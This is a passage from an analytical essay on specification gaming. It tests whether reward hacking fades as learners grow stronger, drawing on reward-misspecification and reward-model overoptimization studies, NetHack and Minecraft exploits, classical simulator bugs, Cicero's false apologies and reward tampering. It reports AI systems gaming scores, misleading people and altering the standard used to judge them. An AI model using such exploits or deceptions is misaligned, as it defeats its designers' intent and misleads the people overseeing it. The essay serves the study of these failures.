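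The sceptic can respond that an exploit learned in training is of little use elsewhere. The shelter task supports this, since hundreds of millions of episodes of building forts in hide-and-seek did not help the agents build a slightly different shelter. However, developers sell coding models to write code, so the models' work after training closely resembles their training. Several of METR's cases of gaming were on software tasks of that sort. The hide-and-seek result gives some reason to doubt that learned exploits will carry over to work less like training, such as negotiating a contract or running a laboratory. But that network had 1.6 million weights and had only ever played one game, and a model trained on much of the internet may generalize quite differently.

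### Reasoning in place of trials

A second reply is an objection to step 4 itself. Even with only a few trials, a system in the real world may be able to work out exploits that the classical learners found only by chance. Lehman and colleagues note that evolution lacks the foresight of human creativity. A system that can reason, however, may recognise an exploit from a description.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 did something like this when it read a scoring program and invented a summary that met its format check. Suppose one random text in a million would have passed that check. A blind searcher would need about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of success, while the model only had to read one file. Measured in bits, the two results are about equally good. Yudkowsky similarly observed, in a reply to a commenter on his second post, that one kind of search can get stuck where another succeeds immediately.

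This evidence shows that a model can game a particular task without hundreds of attempts at it. Trial and error may still have played a part, because the model may have practised similar tricks during training. The exploit was also easy to find for anyone who can read code, whereas the people who wrote the rules that allowed box surfing did not foresee it, even though they knew that agents could push themselves along in mid-air. So knowing all the rules does not guarantee that a reasoner will see every exploit they allow.

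Reasoning alone may not be enough to find some exploits, even in principle. Lehman and colleagues cite a well-known result in computer science that, for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them. The Q*bert bug seems close to this in practice, since Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain it even after watching it happen. A system that had only read the game's manual would have had no reason to suspect the bug existed.

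Combining reasoning with trials can also weaken premise 3. Murphy's Tetris program tested its moves in an emulator, where mistakes had no lasting consequences. An agent with a computer can do something similar. The agents that Prasad and colleagues tested could try several approaches and compare the scores before submitting a final answer. If an agent can accurately copy its target, such as a piece of software, it can experiment on the copy without lasting consequences and start over after each failure. It cannot copy a company or a person so exactly, and an inaccurate copy may mislead it, as the learned model of Doom misled its controller.

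## How gaming changes as the learner gets stronger

If gaming is caused by the learner's weakness, it should become rarer as learners improve. If it comes from optimizing a flawed objective, it should persist or grow until someone fixes the objective. Reports on a single learner, like those on the boat and the claw, don't show which explanation is right. Researchers can test this by making the learner stronger while leaving the flawed reward unchanged, then tracking both the proxy reward and the designer's real measure of success. Gaming has increased if the first rises while the second falls.

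An engineer can make a learner stronger by enlarging its network, training it for longer, giving it finer controls or better sensors, helping it explore, or teaching it the real task first. These changes may not all have the same effect on gaming.

### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early version of this test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, which Ngo and colleagues cite for the claim that better learners game more. They used four simulated environments. In the traffic simulator, the policy sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among cars that imitate human drivers. In the COVID simulator, it raises, lowers or keeps the level of social distancing rules each day for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the glucose simulator, it decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with Type 1 diabetes. The fourth environment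 is Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane along a river.

For each environment, Pan and colleagues wrote a "true" reward, which stands for the intended objective, and at least one proxy that differs from it. Some proxies give the right considerations the wrong weights, some replace one quantity with another that sounds equivalent, and some measure only part of the system. Pan and colleagues trained the learners on the proxy and scored them on the true reward.

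The main thing they varied was the size of the network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the environment.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes, abruptly |
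| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes, abruptly |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Yes, but not abruptly |

Larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the change was sudden. The clearest example is a highway with an on-ramp, where the true reward concerns commute time and the proxy is average speed. Small networks had the self-driving car merge, slowing the traffic a little, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to brake. Pan and colleagues labelled 23 networks of different sizes trained on this proxy and judged 7 problematic. Their example of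 an acceptable policy was a tiny network with a single hidden layer of four units.

Some invented numbers show how the reward for average speed can rise while the reward for short trips falls. Suppose 20 cars cover 600 metres. If the car on the ramp merges, they all drive at 10 metres per second and the average trip takes 60 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 can drive at 11 metres per second, which raises the average speed to 10.45 and saves each of those drivers about 5 seconds. But if the stopped car is stuck for ten minutes, the average trip takes about 82 seconds.

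The change is sudden partly because a car either merges or stays on the ramp. The suddenness still matters in practice, because anyone who had tested the small networks and extended the trend would have expected larger ones to be fine. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad policies automatically by measuring how far a policy's actions differ from those of a smaller, trusted policy. Each of the three detectors they report scored below 60 percent on at least one of five tasks, on a scale where guessing scores 50 percent.

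They also tested three other kinds of strength, each in one environment. In Riverraid, longer training raised the true reward at first and then lowered it while the proxy reward kept rising. The proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, which had done no harm when only the network's size changed. In traffic, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward, although the proxy reward stayed about the same. In the COVID simulator, more testing gave the policy better information about the epidemic, and the true reward fell slightly with no clear change in the proxy reward. The last two results don't fit either side of the argument well, because the better-equipped learners did worse on the true reward without becoming better at earning the proxy reward.

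### How much the nine cases can bear

A sceptic can fairly question some of the "true" rewards. In the glucose simulator, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues judged the treatment by its cost to a patient who cannot afford much, pricing an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. The larger networks' treatment cost more overall, even though one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units, but a doctor could reasonably call it the better treatment. In the COVID case, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure only because the true reward includes a political penalty for acting before people can see the danger. The traffic cases are harder to dismiss, because leaving a car waiting on a ramp forever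 is clearly a bad result.

The four harmless cases show that a flawed reward does not always make a stronger learner do worse. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's ordinary score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer, passed more checkpoints and so scored more. Some agents did find a bug that freezes the plane at the start of the level while the game clock runs on, which let them avoid shooting entirely. Pan and colleagues wrote all nine proxies themselves, so the proportion that caused harm, five out of nine, doesn't indicate how often real rewards go wrong.

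Even the harmful proxies usually rose and fell with the true reward when Pan and colleagues compared the two over 30 attempts by each network they checked. Only the speed proxy on the merging highway was negatively correlated with the true reward. A correlation describes a policy's current behaviour, and further training may lead to behaviour where the relationship no longer holds. In these experiments, the correlation was lower in fully trained policies than in policies from early in training, though generally still high.

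### More optimization against a learned reward

These networks were small and learned each task from scratch. Later the same year, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran a comparable test on language models at OpenAI. The flawed objective, or proxy, was a reward model trained on comparisons between pairs of answers, much as in the claw experiment. Human labels are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human judges. Its scores, which Gao and colleagues call the gold reward, served as the intended objective. The proxies were smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, trained on the larger model's choices.

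They applied optimization in two ways, through reinforcement learning and through best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the policy stays unchanged. It writes n answers to each prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

To measure how much optimization they had applied, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy. For every answer the new policy might give, one takes the logarithm of how many times more probable that answer has become, and averages the result over the new policy's answers. Best-of-n sampling can make an answer at most n times more probable, and the average works out as

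KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives about 5.9 nats, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives about 10.

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold reward closely followed

R(d) = d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d) for reinforcement learning,

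where α and β depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is 1.00 at the peak, which is roughly the best of 150 answers. It is 0.95 for the best of 1,000 and 0.66 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues had chosen the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 before they ran the experiment at 60,000, so the fit there was a real prediction.

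This is hard to reconcile with the idea that gaming is a symptom of weak optimization. A weak search stops on the rising part of the curve, where a higher proxy score still improves the intended outcome. Further search takes the system past the peak, where the intended outcome gets worse.

Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. They had expected it to exploit the reward model sooner, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy therefore did better at the task for a given amount of optimization, without gaming the reward model noticeably more.

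This seems to conflict with the traffic experiments, where larger networks gamed more. One likely reason is that size had different effects in the two settings. A very small network that starts from random weights may be unable to represent or find the exploit. Both language models could already write the answers that the reward model overrated, and the experimenters controlled how hard the system searched for them. The language model comparison also involved only two sizes. Gao and colleagues warn that their models were not capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that these curves may break down if later systems can.

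### Why the curve turns down

Noise alone would not produce the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then also selects for lucky noise, so the gold reward rises by only a fraction of the gain in the proxy:

variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise).

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real. Progress is slower than it looks, but the gold reward never falls.

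Gao and colleagues expect most of the fall to come from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may usually be better in that data, so the reward model learns to score them higher. Optimization then produces answers far longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. If they are right, much of the fault lies in the reward model, which fits the sceptical view that the environment was to blame.

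The results of Gao and colleagues also suggest ways to reduce this gaming. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold reward fell more slowly, and training the reward model on more comparisons also helped once there were more than about 2,000. Developers can also collect new judgements during training and build a new reward model each time. If k rounds divide the distance d equally and nothing else changes, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra β × d × ln k of gold reward. This prediction is calculated from the fitted curve, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

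However, their judge was a model, so the experiment measures the difference between the proxy and that judge, but not any difference between the judge's choices and what people want. Gao and colleagues point out that the claw fooled its human judges through this second kind of difference.

### Later scaling studies

The rise and fall also occurs in some newer methods that train the policy directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits these methods when GPT-4's judgement of which answer is better replaces the gold reward. The exact formula is less certain than the shape, because a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

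The same work partly supports the sceptical view, because smaller models, and models that had moved less from their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. Weak learners may therefore game in cruder ways, even if stronger ones still game.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the best achievable result depends on the amount of preference data. In their mathematical model, the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

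σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

σ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, only more data, not further optimization, can raise the limit.

More data raises the maximum gain slowly. If p is 0.01, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most about 2.3σ, and 500 times as many (300,000) allow at most about 4.2σ.

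Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, choosing among up to 8,192 answers per prompt. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, the peak gold reward closely followed the square root of ln M (R² = 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit). A straight line in M fit much worse (0.571), but ln M without the square root fit almost as well (0.990), so the results for that proxy give little basis for choosing between the two logarithmic formulas. The researchers used the same 4-billion-parameter policy throughout, so they did not test the effect of policy size.

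Their mathematics also shows that if the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward, given the comparisons, more optimization eventually stops helping but never lowers the expected true reward. Real reward models do worse because they give confident scores to answers on which they have no good evidence. The expected true reward therefore falls only if the proxy has errors of this kind and the search goes far enough to reach them.

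### The hallucinated oracle

Smooth curves provide little evidence about exploits that a learner either finds or misses. Two games provide better evidence, but their results support opposite conclusions.

The first is NetHack, the dungeon game in which agents camped on the early levels for points. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) wanted an agent to find the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. The agent received 50 points for standing near her and nothing on the way. No earlier method had made real progress on this task without recordings of human play, so Klissarov and colleagues added a second reward. They showed the language model Llama 2 pairs of the game's short messages, such as "The door opens", and asked which suggested more progress. They then trained a small network to predict these preferences and used its output as the second reward.

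The agent reached the goal in about 30 percent of attempts. (Dharna and colleagues, who retell the story, put it at 40 percent.) But it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold, ate the corpse, and went up to another monster while hallucinating, without attacking it. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters, and sometimes the monster looked like the Oracle. The success check used only what appeared on the screen, so it awarded the 50 points.

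An agent trained on the 50 points alone never found this exploit. It used the same kind of network and training method, so the difference came from the extra reward, which had taught the second agent to fight, survive and explore. The flaw in the success check had always existed, but weaker agents could not reach it. Dharna and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume an environment is free of exploits just because earlier algorithms missed them.

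The agent also found the "Oracle" much more consistently with preferences from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 than with those from the 13- or 7-billion versions. The agent usually found her by hallucinating, so better guidance probably led to more gaming.

Three details complicate this reading. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the instructions to the language model without changing their meaning much, the resulting agent went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. When they changed the success check so that a hallucinating agent could not pass, the agent still solved the task, though less often. So it could do something close to what was intended, and fixing the flaw worked. Third, in a separate task, the same language model guidance that exposed this exploit made another unwanted behaviour rarer. An agent trained on NetHack's score killed its own pet in 99.4 percent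 of games, because that earns points. An agent trained only on the language model's preferences killed it in about 33 percent, with wide variation between runs, and still got a higher score.

### The phantom crafting table

The second game is Minecraft, where players gather materials and craft them into tools, which let them gather better materials. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained a model to imitate people in about 70,000 hours of online video, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe. The model earned a reward for each item along the way.

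Dharna and colleagues describe a flaw in that reward. If a player clicks on an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory without being crafted. The player cannot use it, but the reward counted it. The broadly trained model learned to exploit this flaw, collecting the reward for a crafting table without having the real table it needed to make a pickaxe.

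OpenAI also tried a version trained further on videos of the first few minutes of play. This "early-game" model avoided the trap. Its average reward after reinforcement learning was 25, compared with about 13 for the broad model. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80 percent of ten-minute games and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent. Skilled human players made an iron one in 57 percent and a diamond one in 12 percent.

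According to the original paper, the early-game model was the broad model with extra training, although Dharna and colleagues describe it as having trained only on early play. It had therefore kept most of what the broad model had learned and gained practice at the steps where the broad model went wrong. Before any reinforcement learning, the broad model made a crafting table about once in five hours of play, and the extra training multiplied that rate by two and a half.

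A simple calculation shows how practice can remove an exploit. Suppose the phantom trick works in 90 percent of attempts and real crafting in only 30 percent, and a table earns 1 point either way. A real table also brings a chance q of going on to later items worth 24 points. The trick is worth 0.9 on average, and real crafting is worth

0.3 × (1 + 24q).

Real crafting is better once q exceeds 1/12, or about 8 percent, so the phantom is better only for a learner that nearly always fails at the later steps. These numbers are invented, but the researchers give the same kind of explanation. They also suggest that the early-game model was less likely to stumble on the trick because it had a stronger habit of crafting properly. No experiment separated the two explanations.

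The phantom table may also explain less than the retelling implies. Dharna and colleagues write that the broad model failed to learn even the prerequisites for a pickaxe. The original paper says that the model learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces, but got no further because it almost never smelted iron by chance. These accounts are hard to reconcile, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 13 and 25 comes from the exploit.

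### Which improvements raise gaming and which lower it

The examples differ in how much reward the intended behaviour earns. In Minecraft, real crafting leads to far more reward than the phantom, so a learner that becomes good enough at the task has a reason to give up the trick. The sceptic is right in this case that weak learners game because they cannot manage the real task. On the merging highway, leaving the car on the ramp earns more than any normal merge, however skilled the driving, just as circling earned more than racing in CoastRunners. The real Oracle and the hallucinated one both earn 50 points, so the agent will tend towards whichever it can reach more easily or sooner.

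Better exploration increases gaming when the exploit is hard to reach, as the yellow mold was. More optimization against a fixed proxy also increases gaming, once it passes the point where the proxy is reliable. This happened with longer training in Riverraid and with searches through more answers in language models. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found more gaming after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which may be another example.

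Practice at the intended task reduces gaming if completing the task honestly earns more proxy reward than the exploit. Better reward models and corrected success checks reduce gaming more directly, because they change how much reward the exploit earns. But these are improvements to the objective, and a learner does not gain them by becoming more capable.

Model size has no consistent effect on gaming. Larger networks gamed more in five of Pan and colleagues' nine cases, and two sizes of language model gamed about equally when Gao and colleagues applied the same amount of optimization. In the 2026 gridworld experiments, larger models did not avoid the exploits.

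To predict whether a more capable system will stop gaming a particular reward, a designer therefore has to compare the best honest result with the best exploit. The best honest result is often easy to estimate, but estimating the best exploit requires knowing about exploits that no learner has yet found. The checks on the Oracle task, for example, looked sound until an agent could survive thousands of turns on the first level.

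## What counts as a buggy environment

Premise 3 of the objection is that the environments in the classical cases were plainly defective. In the loosest sense this is true of every case, because gaming always exposes a gap between how an environment works and how its designer thought it worked. The sceptic needs the narrower claim that the environment was broken in the way faulty software is, and that a careful designer would have noticed beforehand.

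### Four sources of an exploit

An exploit may rely on faulty physics or code, such as a simulator that lets one solid leg pass through another. It may rely on a score that doesn't match the designers' purpose, even though everything works as built. The CoastRunners boat earned its points this way. It may rely on a flawed observer or sensor, such as the single camera angle in the claw experiment. Or it may rely on an influence outside the intended task that the designers never considered.

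Dharna and colleagues use a coarser division, based on the usual repair. They blame the reward if designers have to change what earns it, and the environment if they have to fix a bug or enforce an unstated rule. They call the boundary fuzzy, and an early exploit in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game shows why. The play area originally had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards with it forever. The researchers enclosed the area and penalized leaving it, so we can't tell from the repair whether the reward or the environment was flawed.

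*Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the public list behind the DeepMind post, has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. The tally below counts an entry as a true bug if simulated physics or program code did something its makers had not built it to do. This classification is based on the list's description or a fuller account of the same case. Each entry counts once, under the source that seems to matter most.

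| Source of the exploit | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty physics or code | 19 clear, 5 doubtful | Robot that hooked its legs together, Q*bert's blinking platforms |
| Score that departs from the purpose | 25 | CoastRunners boat, flipped Lego block, Tetris pause |
| Flawed observer or sensor | 8 | Claw, Avida organisms that halted when tested |
| Influence from outside the task | 5 | Evolved radio, deleted target files |

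True bugs therefore make up 31 percent of the list, or 39 percent with the doubtful entries. Two of the five doubtful entries involve errors in a learned model, including the Doom agent's vanishing fireballs. The third is a key that reappears in Montezuma's Revenge, which may be intended. The fourth is the Q*bert trick of luring an enemy off the edge, which Lehman and colleagues call a known bug but which is not labeled as one in the list. In the fifth, creatures in a game about evolution gained energy by suffocating themselves.

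Other readers would classify some entries differently. People also submitted examples because they were striking, so these shares don't measure how often each kind of exploit occurs. Still, the list gives little support to the idea that the classical cases mostly involve broken simulators.

Of the 19 clear bugs, 12 are errors in how a program simulated motion, matter or contact, and these have no counterpart in the physical world. The other seven are ordinary coding faults of a kind that real software also has. One of the seven involves a language model, so it isn't a classical case. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward and of a penalty meant to keep the writing natural, and the model learned to produce fluent obscenity. The model didn't have to discover the error, because any learner trained on the reversed reward would have learned the same behavior.

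### Tall creatures, absent soldiers and a radio

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, together with the small neural networks that controlled their joints. On land, he scored each creature by its average ground speed during a simulated life of ten seconds, and he hoped for limbs or a snake-like motion. According to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures instead became tall and rigid and fell over. Some somersaulted as they landed, which carried them further.

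This behaviour did not depend on a physics bug. A uniform pole of height h that topples about its foot moves its centre h/2 to the side, so over ten seconds it averages h/20 per second. Doubling the height doubles the score, as it would with a real pole. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle at the start of the simulation before he began to reward motion.

A later project by Krcah shows that a repaired measure can also fail. Krcah bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but a few were towers that never moved. Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Some creatures now appeared to jump nearly ten times as high. They had a heavy head on a long thin pole, kicked the foot of the pole upwards and fell on their heads. Both exploits depended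 on what Krcah chose to measure, and neither needed a simulator fault.

The two StarCraft II cases come from a single benchmark, in which a separate agent controls each unit of a small army. In the shield case, the reward didn't match the intended goal. Suppose an enemy unit has 100 hit points and a shield worth 50, and each point of damage earns 1. Killing it at once earns 150. Letting the shield recover n times first earns 150 + 50n, so each recovery raises the possible score until the battle ends. The researchers had added this reward to make learning easier, and the regenerating shields were an ordinary part of the game.

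The other StarCraft case is harder to classify. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that in the first experiments without the added damage reward, the scores rose and the team thought training was going well. Then they watched the battles. The agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in game AI, which is fairly competent, then took over the army and fought for them. (Dharna and colleagues place this after the repair of the shield exploit, which doesn't sit easily with Foerster's "first experiments".)

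Each part of that system worked. The agents' side did defeat the enemy, and the built-in AI behaved as programmed. The problem was in the connection between the game and the training software, which handed over control at a boundary nobody had expected to matter. This case fits best as an influence from outside the intended task. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could not step in, but Dharna and colleagues note that if they had penalized the handover instead, the same behaviour would have counted as a reward flaw.

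Bird and Layzell evolved their radio on real hardware, so there was no simulator that could be wrong. When the experimenters viewed the winning circuit's output on an oscilloscope, its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Their scoring sampled only 2 milliseconds of output, which is 50 cycles at 25 kHz, so a circuit could pass as an oscillator by relaying a signal picked up from elsewhere, if that signal held steady for that long.

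The radio falls under three of the four sources: the scoring rewarded circuits that were only amplifiers, the sample was too short, and the signal came from outside the task. A longer sample would probably have exposed the fluctuation. The sceptic can also point out that Bird and Layzell removed the capacitors to see whether evolution would use unplanned properties of the hardware, though they weren't looking for a radio in particular.

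Adrian Thompson had earlier evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high tone from a low one. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly, but only at the temperatures in his laboratory. When he disabled the parts of the chip that were not connected to the main circuit, the circuit performed worse. The public list includes this case, although the circuit did the task Thompson set. It is better evidence of effects in real hardware that designers leave out than of gaming.

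### Whether anyone could have seen the faults

Most of these defects look obvious once someone has described them. Lehman and colleagues warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning of it. A section of their collection, "Unintended Debugging", covers cases in which evolution exposed faults that researchers had not known about.

Sims's swimming creatures are one example. His simulator used a simple Euler method, which holds speeds and forces fixed for a short time step and then recalculates them. This worked well for typical motion, but some creatures learned to twitch small body parts very fast and shot through the water at impossible speeds. The reason is easiest to see for a part that swings like a weight on a spring. The basic Euler method multiplies its energy at every step by

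1 + (ωΔt)²,

where Δt is the length of the step and ω measures how fast the part swings. If ωΔt is 0.01, the energy grows by 1 percent in 100 steps and nobody notices. If it is 0.2, the energy grows about fiftyfold. (The numbers are invented.) Watching ordinary creatures would not have revealed the problem, because it hardly existed at ordinary speeds.

Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with soft-bodied robots. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells, on the assumption that these were more stable. Evolution produced creatures with only a few cells, and the time steps became so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The correcting force then pushed the creature up and along. The designers knew the longer steps were an approximation, but had not considered that evolution could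 make it worse by shrinking the creatures.

In the late 1990s, Feldt used an evolutionary program to develop software that would brake an aircraft smoothly as it caught a cable on a carrier deck. He expected slow progress over many generations but almost immediately got nearly perfect solutions. He could find no bug in the evolutionary program, so he checked the physics simulator. Some solutions created forces too large for the computer to store, and the number rolled over to zero. A 16-bit counter, for instance, can only count to 65,535, so it registers 65,536 as 0. With the force recorded as zero, the simulator calculated no stress on the pilot or the plane and gave a perfect score to a landing that would have been catastrophic.

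Feldt caught the fault because the results were too good too soon. The StarCraft team had no such clue, since their scores rose as they would have in successful training. Moriarty and Miikkulainen had the opposite clue, as evolving a controller for a simulated robot arm was taking five times as long as before. A change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor without their knowledge, and the arm was reaching its targets by whipping its elbow to turn the whole robot.

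Calling these environments plainly defective would be a stretch, but some others fit the description. When MIT Lincoln Labs tested the repair program GenProg on faulty sorting software, the tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg made the software return an empty list, which always counts as sorted. Experienced testers try an empty list early on. Another team used evolution to design a lens system and got a lens more than 20 metres thick, because nobody had limited the thickness.

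The cases are also subject to a selection effect. Oversights that embarrassed the people who made them may never have reached a collection of surprises, so the cases show only that some exploited faults were well hidden.

### Quick environments and clean games

A careful sceptic can drop the word "plainly" and keep most of premise 3. Researchers often build an environment for one experiment, with few people and little time, and flaws in it have few consequences. Product developers have testers, users who complain and a reason to fix the flaws they find. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning*, a brief from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that gaming has turned up repeatedly "in research settings". Repairs also tend to work. After Sims patched his simulator, his creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics, and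 the GenProg researchers eventually got properly repaired programs.

The sceptic can add that reinforcement learning achieved its most famous results in games such as Go and poker, where the program is scored on winning and winning is also the purpose, so there is almost nothing to exploit. Libratus, a program that beat leading professionals at no-limit Texas Hold'em in 2017, would sometimes bet everything it had on a pot of one or two hundred dollars. Top players had ignored such bets because they associated them with bad play. Noam Brown, who led the project, says that professionals have since taken them up. The strategy was strange, but it was not specification gaming, because the human players were trying to win the same chips. On this view, a strong learner in a sound environment becomes good at the task.

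I think the contrast between research and products is weaker than it sounds, though the point about repairs is right within limits. StarCraft II and Q*bert were commercial products long before any researcher trained an agent on them. Lehman and colleagues report that Q*bert's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the blinking-platform bug after decades of play. The robots in NERO, a video game in which players train a squad, walked up walls with a special wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the Torque game engine.

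Even environments vetted by experts can have bugs. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and they supplied a well-vetted model of the forces between atoms. The evolutionary algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. When the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, Punch's team asked why the physics model had not caught that case. The physicists patched the model, but the algorithm found a second arrangement that broke a different law, and they ended the collaboration. Several incidents at well-funded AI developers in 2026 also arose from misconfigured test environments.

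Ordinary testing also misses some faults even when testers work hard. Suppose a fault appears in one of every million sequences of actions, and users neither seek nor avoid it. A thousand users who each try a hundred sequences together have about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. If the fault increases its reward, a learner that encounters it once can end up using it most of the time. A system can therefore have an excellent record with human users and still contain many faults that an optimizer could exploit.

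The clean games show that gaming disappears when the score matches the designer's purpose and the game enforces its rules. They are weaker evidence that designers can usually meet both conditions. One entry on the public list describes a reimplementation of AlphaGo that learned to pass forever when passing was an allowed move, so even Go needs a correct implementation. The StarCraft agents that left the field were rewarded for winning battles, without the added reward for damage, and still avoided the task.

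Meta's program Cicero raises a further difficulty. It played Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal, in natural language, and its developers trained it to send only messages that matched its plans. According to Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, when Cicero planned to act against another player, it generated honest messages, a filter rejected them as bad strategy, and Cicero sent nothing. On the next turn, it would quite often apologise and claim not to have seen the other player's message in time. Zijlstra presumes that it learned this excuse from its training data, in which people often give it after a silence.

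Cicero played Diplomacy well, so it had no need to game the score. But its developers also wanted it to be honest, and their rule covered statements about plans but not silence or excuses. Most work outside games has similar requirements. A person who hires an accountant wants low taxes, but also wants the accountant to obey the law, mislead no one and mention anything odd in the books. No single year-end result measures all of this the way a win measures success in Go.

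### A mistaken assumption in place of a bug

In their reply to premise 3, Krakovna and colleagues call the mistaken assumption behind a bug "a failure of abstraction". A designer works with a simplified picture of the environment, in which legs are solid or the judges' files stay where they are, but the agent acts in the environment itself. If a difference between the two allows a higher score, the agent can learn to exploit it during training. The designer may never have stated the false assumption, and probably never thought about the detail.

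Krakovna and colleagues give an example outside a simulator, a system that manages traffic. Its designers might assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security vulnerabilities, and a sufficiently clever agent might find some. The researchers expect designers to make more false assumptions as tasks become too complex for anyone to consider every detail.

The reply explains why fixing one simulator bug does not settle the matter, and it accounts for cases such as the radio, where there was no simulator. But it proves little on its own, because nearly every engineering failure involves a mistaken assumption, including bridge collapses that involve no optimizer. A false assumption leads to gaming only if the error also raises the score, the agent can reach it, and nobody notices in time. These conditions are easily met in simulators, where faults in the physics provide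 free energy, the agent can try millions of odd movements, and a researcher may look only at the final score.

The traffic system would face harder conditions. An agent cannot gain free energy by twitching on a real road. It would have to find a security hole in equipment that other people maintain and may be watching, and a failed attempt could get it switched off. The example is also hypothetical, so it illustrates how the reasoning would extend to the real world but is not evidence that it does. The physical cases on record are modest. A hobbyist connected a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, and rewarded it for speed and for not hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because the Roomba had no bumpers at the back. The mistaken assumption in this real-world case was about as serious as the one behind the flipped block.

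Designers commonly assume that an agent's actions cannot affect its specification. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this holds for an agent sealed inside a simulator but not for one acting in the world, where the reward function is stored on a computer and the user's preferences are in the user's head. Their traffic system could earn high reward by giving people useful directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. They call the second kind of influence reward tampering.

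GenProg's deleted target files are a small example of a system altering the standard used to judge it, since the candidate programs could access the files that defined a correct answer. The researchers could prevent this by changing the test or forbidding certain operations, but no one can stop a system that advises users from being able to influence their preferences.

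## What a weak system can show about a strong one

According to premise 4 of the objection, we can learn little about capable systems from how weak learners behave in defective environments. Whether that is true depends on what someone wants to conclude from a case. People have used the classical cases to prove that gaming can happen, to suggest how often it happens, and to illustrate a cause that they argue for on other grounds.

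A single counterexample is enough to disprove the belief that a sensible-looking reward always produces the intended behaviour, and the boat is one, however simple its learner was. A commenter on *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the 2018 post that introduced the public list of cases, valued the examples in this way, as a "proof of concept" of something going wrong. They can serve this purpose even if they involve only weak optimizers in buggy environments. But the boat proves only that a narrow learner can game a video game, and a stronger claim needs a case from harder conditions.

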